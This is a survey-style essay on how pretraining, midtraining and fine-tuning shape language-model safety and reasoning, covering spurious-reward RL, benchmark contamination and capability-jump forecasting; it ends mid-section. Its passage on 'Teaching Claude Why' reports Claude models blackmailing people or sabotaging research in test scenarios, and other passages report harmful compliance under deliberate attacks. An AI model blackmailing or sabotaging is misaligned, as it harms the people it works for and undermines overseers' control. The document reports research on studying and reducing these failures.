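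OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Midtraining comes between general pretraining and post-training, and usually uses a smaller, more selective set of texts. At this stage, one copy of the model was trained on documents about aligned AI, a second on documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

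On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at or above the model trained on neither. On tasks the models had to carry out, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment problems may matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well. The large pretraining effect may thus be limited to tests that resemble the documents, although OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of them and more might have had a wider effect.

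### Safety lessons in the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web pages in the pretraining data to explain their dangers, added refusal dialogues and moral lessons, and tagged unsafe passages. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter base model completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on ordinary text.

In a later test, after safety tuning and some unrelated training, a model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their result also weakens the suggestion that filtering alone explains why Gemma 2's base model refuses, though the filters and tests differed.

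*Beyond Safe Data* inserts the safety reflections discussed earlier, short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. They lowered the base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92% before any fine-tuning. Whether this improvement lasted depended on the post-training. The next table gives the rates of harmful compliance under one kind of deliberate attack for all four combinations of pretraining and post-training.

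| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with reflections | 65.5% | 7.5% |

After ordinary post-training, the reflections in pretraining made no useful difference. When post-training also included reflections, those in pretraining lowered the rate by a further 10 points. The two sets of reflections therefore reinforced each other, whereas in the invented example earlier they overlapped. Pretraining had given the model something useful, but only a compatible fine-tune preserved it. Reflections in post-training lowered the rate substantially with either kind of pretraining, by 47 points in the first row and 58 in the second.

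These models are small, and the result may change with size. Models trained on reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognising unsafe text, but at 4 billion parameters they were still behind models that were also trained on reflections in pretraining.

### Reliability and range

A behaviour that a base model shows only some of the time may be too unreliable for a product. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that small changes to the opening of an answer moved an Olmo base model's rate of harmful responses between 0.2% and 42.4%. Another opening made it refuse harmless requests as well. An average refusal rate of 48% could therefore come from a model that nearly always refuses with one wording and hardly ever with another. One purpose of fine-tuning is to make the model refuse harmful requests consistently across wordings without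 also refusing harmless ones.

Evidence that a model can recognise a harmful request is weaker still. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), further training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 cases. As the title indicates, researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activity. So finding a similar internal signal in a base model would not show that the model refuses reliably, or that its refusals would survive later training.

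Fine-tuning may also have to cover situations where the model learned the wrong behaviour in pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach a goal. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%, which surprised them because the examples were so close to the test. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The small effect of the first fine-tune therefore came from weak training data, since better examples had a much larger effect on the same model.

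Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to what the model learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI, and to safety training that failed to correct it. That training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the scenarios involved an AI using tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that a scaled-down version of the older training reduced misalignment only slightly in a smaller model and stopped helping early on.

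Earlier training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about admirable AI, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and models trained on such documents still did better throughout later reinforcement learning. That is more encouraging than OpenAI's result, but Anthropic used different documents and followed them with training aimed at harmlessness. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values because of documents they were trained on beforehand. But post-training can also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that it improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover.

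An invented world makes it easier to separate the effects of the training stages, because ordinary pretraining cannot have taught its rules. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters and a fictional charter of seven rules for sending out trading ships. Some models were trained on documents about all seven rules and others on unrelated text, and then both groups were fine-tuned on examples of only five. Both groups followed those five rules as fully as the test could measure. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Fine-tuning was therefore enough for the rules it covered, and the documents helped with the other two, though unreliably.

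Fine-tuning could also override the documents. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit, and a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. A model that has a behaviour before fine-tuning may therefore not have it afterwards.

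### Tests near the ceiling

If Baines and colleagues had tested only the five demonstrated rules, they would have concluded that the documents did nothing, because the models scored so close to the maximum on those rules that the test could not separate them (a ceiling effect).

Ceiling effects are common in tests of plain harmful requests. Maini and colleagues' two models both complied with almost none after safety tuning, although their base models had differed by 33 points. The difference reappeared after further training unrelated to safety, with the ordinary model complying with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with about 8%. The models in *Beyond Safe Data* also all complied with almost no direct requests and differed only under attack.

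The same problem arises with released models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break the company's rules. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later model, puts that model's rate at 99.78% and describes the test as saturated. The score rose by only about one percentage point, so someone who looks only at the scores could miss that the failure rate fell by more than four-fifths, from 1.24% to 0.22%. Anthropic updates its prompts between releases, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

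A researcher needs about 21,000 prompts per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 0.22% to 0.11% with 80% power, compared with about 175 for a fall from 22% to 11%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on harmlessness, with high scores on single requests. Because those scores are high, the similarity is little evidence of whether the newer model's safety training added anything.

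Scores near a test's ceiling make the two explanations hard to tell apart. If a model scores 99% before and after a fine-tune, the behaviour was already present on those prompts, but the fine-tune may still have helped with harder ones. Developers can make tests harder, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of its safeguards. The test also has to measure the right thing. Baines and colleagues' two models followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time but endorsed it about equally often when asked, so an interview about values would have missed the difference.

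### An experiment on a frontier model

To settle the question for a leading model, its developer would need to train four versions. Two would be pretrained on the ordinary text, and two on text that excludes the suspected source of the behaviour, such as chatbot transcripts and documents about how AI should behave. One of each pair would then get the full post-training, and the other would get the same post-training without the safety examples. Comparing chat models with base models, as Kissane and colleagues did, mixes the effect of safety examples with the effect of learning to hold a conversation.

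| Effect of safety training without the suspected text | Effect with the ordinary text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Pretraining had already supplied the behaviour |
| Small, with room to improve | Small, with room to improve | The safety training is weak |
| Large | Large | The safety training adds something that pretraining lacks |
| Small | Large | The safety training builds on what pretraining taught |

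The developer should test all four versions on the same prompts, in many wordings, and include harmless requests, long tasks with tools, and situations that neither the documents nor the safety examples cover. Repeating the tests after some unrelated training would show whether models with equal scores are equally robust. To save money, the developer could branch from a checkpoint before midtraining and use smaller models to estimate the variation between seeds.

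Outsiders can't run this experiment or check it without information that developers rarely publish. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) concentrates on base models because the safety data and training methods behind released chat models are secret, which makes their refusals hard to explain. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods may not match what leading companies do, and they ask for more openness. The most useful disclosures would be:

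- how the developer filtered the pretraining text, and how much of it was synthetic, instructional or copied from chatbots
- what the safety examples covered, and at which stage the model saw them
- results from the same tests before and after each stage, with the exact prompts and the number of failures

Access to the intermediate checkpoints would let outside researchers repeat those tests with harder prompts once the published ones are saturated.

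## Whether reinforcement learning creates the gains credited to it

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at problems that take many steps, such as mathematics and programming, but the measured gains can give the training too much credit or too little. If a base model can solve a problem but seldom does, a little training can raise its score a lot and appear to have created the ability. The same training appears useless on a model that already solves the problem reliably, because the score doesn't rise.

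In the most common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe how this works with GRPO, a popular training algorithm:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.
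3. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If one answer in four is right, it scores +1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. This is a reason to suspect that training mainly strengthens existing abilities. But many small changes could still lead the model to write solutions that the base model would almost never have written.

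A checker's mistakes weaken the training signal. If they are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, they multiply it by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A grader that tosses a coin accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 0 and the model should learn nothing. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but it learned nothing when half were reversed.

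### Gains from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics. They trained copies of the model for 300 steps with different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
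| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Someone who had run only the training with correct answers would have credited the checker with all 29.1 points. The coin-toss run controls for everything in the training except information about which answers are right, so only 7.7 points can be credited to that information.

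In two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, rewards unrelated to correctness almost never improved the models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Shao and colleagues think the training made Qwen2.5-Math use an existing method more often. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Without any training, making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

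Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math. But Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing that word left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. This kind of reward helps only if the model already associates the rewarded habit with good answers.

Rewards for correct answers did more than strengthen the model's habit of writing code. The share of answers containing code rose at first under these rewards, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. When the checker rejected every answer containing code, rewards for correct answers still helped, but rewards for the right format no longer did.

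### Leaked problems and badly tested baselines

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

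Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these. Rewards decided by coin toss made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this pattern. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition, coin tosses added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

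Contamination probably accounts for much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but the arithmetic test doesn't show how much. Evaluating a long expression requires exact calculation and leaves little choice of method, so a model that improves by switching to a better method might not improve on that test even if it had memorised nothing.

Part of the gain may come from testing the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised scores for the same models. Most reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested base model. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models scored much lower when questions were put in the official chat format, which they had not learned. Much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting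 to that format. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text can raise its score.

### Clipping and model strength

Shao and colleagues suggest that coin-toss rewards can improve a model because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The rule may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, in three different ways, coin-toss rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

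Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they trained the same model, clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The results of training on random rewards vary so much from run to run that a few runs can support either account.

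Chen and colleagues instead argue that strong models are better able to benefit from random rewards. Suppose a model writes G answers, n of them right, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average. An accurate checker would give the right answers a total credit of n(G − n)/G. Rewards assigned by coin toss give them zero on average, so the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. Their argument helps explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but not where its improvement comes from.

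Chen and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 gained about as much from coin-toss rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Contamination alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It may still have contributed to the Llama result, because they also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

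Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the quality of the answers from the state of the model that learns from them. They took one checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B from the end of pretraining, which scored 2.5% on generated arithmetic problems, and another from early in midtraining, which scored 13.5%. They trained each checkpoint in 16 runs, using the same answers and the same coin-toss rewards for both.

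| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which model wrote the answers, so the difference must come partly from what that checkpoint had already learned. Leaked answers can't explain all of the gain, because the problems were newly generated.

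Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, which left the model nothing to solve. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% on real problems reached up to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Random tokens with random rewards can hardly teach mathematics, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use. But the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. In the experiment with shared answers, one run reached 80% even though its group gained only 4.5 points on average.

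### Giving every model the same practice

If a base model scores badly because it is unfamiliar with the kind of test, researchers can train every model on that kind of test before comparing them. This design is called train-before-test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used it to compare older and newer base models. The problem they had in mind is different from contamination. A developer can include many multiple-choice questions in the pretraining text, for example, without including any from the test itself. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted

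accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + βN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so β is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

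They checked the method by creating such a lead. Fine-tuning some copies of the older models put those copies ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared when all the copies were given more practice. On two other tests, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, but led by 11 to 12 points when the model had to choose from a list of answers. MMLU showed the same pattern, which suggests that the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not know much more.

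Practice also made scores rise less abruptly with scale. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about one twenty-third of that compute, and a linear fit to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. So a good part of the sudden jump came from the smaller models' unfamiliarity with the task.

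Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. The practice they gave each model was itself reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions, where the model's most common answer earned the reward. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had practised, that lead almost disappeared.

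The change was extreme for one small Llama model. Before practice, its base version scored 0.6% on MATH-500 and its reinforcement-trained version scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The scores before practice come from the original papers, so some of these gaps may reflect different test conditions, the problem that Chandak and colleagues identified.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers) kept a consistent lead after practice. They had learned things from a stronger model's solutions that the base model could not recover by practising on its own answers.

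### Whether the practice itself teaches

Giving both models the same practice also trains the comparison model, and training is the treatment being tested. Suppose a base model scores 40% and its reinforcement-trained version scores 70%, and both score 71% after practice. The base model may have had the ability all along and needed only to learn the format, or the practice may have taught it the ability, as reinforcement learning had taught the other model. The scores would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability.

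This is a serious objection to Wang and Heckel's strongest conclusion, that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. To test whether models had merely adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly equal, which rules out much memorising of individual questions, but a model that had learned a general skill would also score about the same on both.

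Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer limits what it can learn from training, at least initially. If the model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no wrong answer in more than 20%, this reward can raise its accuracy on that problem to 100% without any outside information. If its most common answer is wrong, the same reward makes it give that answer more often. Wang and Heckel saw a bad case of this on a medical test with four possible diagnoses. Without the initial training on labelled cases, one model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

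The practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their models is easier to mistake for teaching, because 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a good deal of mathematics. Their result with reworded questions is better evidence that the models were unfamiliar with the form of the questions, since rewording a question involves no training.

### A cue of two tokens

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* leaves the model unchanged and sets only the first two tokens of its answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". These raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

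The researchers chose these openings without looking at correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, had it attempt 30 training problems 16 times with each, and kept the opening after which its answers agreed most. Longer answers don't explain the gain. With some other openings, the model wrote answers twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored lower than it did with no opening supplied, and the chosen opening still helped when the researchers cut all answers to the same length.

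The probability of an answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening:

p(opening, rest) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

Reinforcement learning mainly changed how the models began their responses. The cue's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. When the base version of Olmo continued from an opening that the trained version had written, it was about as accurate as the trained version.

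The same training can therefore look powerful or useless depending on the baseline. When the researchers trained Olmo with the cue in place, it started at an accuracy that ordinary training took about 100 steps to reach, and further training added little. A study that used the model with the cue as its baseline would have reported almost no effect from training, because the cue had already produced most of the gain.

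The cue's effect came from the training data. In Olmo's midtraining text, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that text and repeated the midtraining from the same checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after midtraining on the unedited text. In another version, they also put "Okay" in front of questions. The model trained on that version responded to "Okay" by writing a new question instead of solving the one it had, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

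These edits show how a word becomes linked to reasoning, but not where the model learned to reason. "Okay" already helped before midtraining, and still helped after the researchers removed it from the midtraining text. Since the reasoning examples were synthetic, another model presumably wrote them. If that model learned its style through reinforcement learning, some of the effect of reinforcement learning was already in Olmo's baseline, and we can't tell from the experiment whether ordinary human text would have been enough.

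### Equal scores with different potential

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but rarely uses it. Mao and colleagues propose measuring "reachability", the highest average score that a given kind of training can achieve from a checkpoint within a fixed budget. Subtracting the checkpoint's current score from its reachability gives the room for improvement.

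Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on generated arithmetic, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Training with coin-toss rewards provides a second measurement, because those rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Comparing the two kinds of reward across the model's development shows three stages.

| Stage of training | Correct rewards | Coin-toss rewards |
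|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Little gain | Little gain |
| Later pretraining | Clear gain | Little gain |
| Midtraining | Clear gain | Large gain in some runs |

If reinforcement learning has no effect early in pretraining, the model doesn't yet have enough to build on, and the null result is no evidence that reinforcement learning would fail later. Later in pretraining, the model needs information about correctness to improve, so the reward contributes something that the model's existing habits do not. By midtraining, even random rewards can sometimes bring out the ability, so a gain after training with correct rewards is much weaker evidence that those rewards created it.

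### From small models to frontier training

For Qwen2.5-Math, a large gain on MATH-500 does not show that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, because rewarding answers at random produces most of the same gain. The broader claim that this kind of training only brings out abilities the model already had is doubtful even for small models. Qwen2.5-Math improved steadily on new arithmetic problems only when the rewards were correct, and Wu and colleagues report that its performance then exceeded the base model's ceiling.

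That ceiling is an estimate and may be too low. On MATH-500, Wu and colleagues estimated it as the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Training that makes the model solve such problems reliably would appear to exceed the ceiling, even though the base model could already solve them.

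Neither claim extends safely to the largest commercial models. Shao and colleagues limit their hypothesis to the amounts of computing used in open-source projects. The largest model in these reinforcement learning experiments had 32 billion parameters, and many runs lasted only a few hundred steps. With longer training, a model can learn enough from easier problems that those the base model never solved start to provide a useful signal. A study that stops after 300 steps may miss this. On the other hand, a frontier base model may have been trained on far more examples of step-by-step reasoning than these small models, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to add.

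A developer could test this by giving the base model its best prompt and opening and letting it attempt new problems thousands of times. The developer would then train one copy with correct rewards and another with rewards decided by coin toss, a control that the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. If only the copy trained with correct rewards could solve problems that the base model had failed every time, it would be hard to attribute the gain to an ability the base model already had.

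## Whether an expected capability jump happened and was news

A new AI model can be better than every earlier one and still disappoint, because people compare it with what they expected as well as with what they had. Suppose the best existing model scores 60 on a test, forecasters expect its successor to score 70, and the successor scores 66. Ability has risen by 6 points, but the surprise is −4. In general,

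rise in ability = expected rise + surprise

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test and forecasters expect its successor to score 70. If the successor does score 70, the score has risen by 10 but the surprise is zero. Test scores measure the rise. Forecasts and market prices can help measure the surprise, but they hardly move when progress matches expectations. The lack of a market reaction to a release is therefore poor evidence that the new model is no better than the old one.

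### Which earlier model to compare with

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model an incremental, on-trend step that should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. But the gain over GPT-4 was very large. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives scores of 25 for GPT-4 and 69 for GPT-5 on a composite of leading benchmarks. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's.

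GPT-5's lead over the models just before it was much smaller. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The table adds scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Earlier model | Released | GPT-5's lead on the index | GPT-5's time horizon as a multiple |
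|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23.8 points | 25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12.4 points | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.9 points | 1.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2.5 points | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.1 points | 1.2 |

Comparing GPT-5 with o3-pro alone could easily produce a null result. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3-pro on the index is 146.0 to 151.3, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.

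GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 and o3 differ greatly in size but imply nearly the same pace. The doubling time is the number of days between two releases divided by the number of doublings. For GPT-4 to GPT-5 that is 877 / log₂ 25, or about 189 days. For o3 to GPT-5 it is 113 / log₂ 1.49, or about 197 days. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at about 196 days. The gain over o3 was small mainly because less than four months had passed between the releases.

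Short gaps between new leading models are now normal. The Decoder, a news site, reports from Epoch's data that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while later leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* likewise attributes the feeling of a slowdown to frequent releases with smaller steps. Wildeford mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered calling GPT-4.5, o1 or o3 GPT-5. If OpenAI had released none of the three, GPT-5 would have looked like a much bigger leap over the company's earlier models, though the underlying progress would have been the same.

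The right comparison depends on the decision. A company that already pays for o3 needs to know the gain over o3, while a new customer needs to know the gain over the best model on sale. GPT-4 is a sensible baseline for someone who wants to know how much the technology improved in 29 months. None of these comparisons isolates what a particular training method contributed.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about five and a half minutes (137 / 25), so a good part of GPT-5's 25-fold gain was below 30 minutes,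 where increases are easier.

The time horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. Some apparent jumps also come from models' familiarity with the kind of test. These jumps disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice.

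### Progress that stays on trend

A new method can raise scores even when the result is on trend. Suppose scores have risen by 10 points a year, mostly because developers found a new method each year. This year's method adds 7 points and other improvements add 3. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected the 10-point gain, but without the new method the gain would have been 3. The trend is a poor estimate of progress without new methods because it already includes what they usually add.

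Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, are a likely real example. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the frontier of Epoch's index has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to lead its class, scored 137.6, and seven weeks later o3 scored 147.1. Anyone who now takes 14 points a year as the normal pace will find later reasoning models unremarkable, even if this training accounts for more than half of it.

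The 8-point difference is only a rough estimate of what reasoning training adds, because developers moved their effort to reasoning models, and the slower line may therefore understate how fast non-reasoning models would otherwise have improved. Separately, Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but it warns that the speed-up may be confined to areas such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. To measure what reasoning training added, a developer would have to train the same model without it.

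Forecasters also have to choose which stretch of history to extend. In January 2026, METR's updated tasks gave a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record but 131 days from 2023 onwards. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the slower rate predicts a horizon of about 12 hours by November 20, 2026, and the faster one about 27.5 hours. On that date, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is almost exactly what the recent trend predicted and more than twice the long trend's prediction. The match is approximate because METR had moved to new, harder tasks. It had acknowledged in January that the latest models were near the ceiling of the older tasks.

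### Forecasts as baselines

People can forecast more than a straight line would, because they may know about methods that haven't yet affected the scores. But most of the recent forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what happened over 18 months with forecasts by superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), AI researchers, company leaders and himself.

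| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

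Todd's forecasts were higher than most. He thinks they were still too low partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The same progress fell short of other forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Whether 2025 was surprising therefore depends on whose expectations are the baseline. For a study of market prices, the relevant expectations are those of investors, which researchers usually have to infer.

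The forecast also has to come from just before the event. Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, so the gap between his 32% and the later 94% includes more than a year of releases. By the end of 2025 the score was 40%, and anyone following the scores would have raised their forecast for 2026. Comparing the old forecast with the next model's score would attribute earlier surprises to that model.

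### Evidence that people already had

A result that someone was already certain of cannot change that person's beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a result E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

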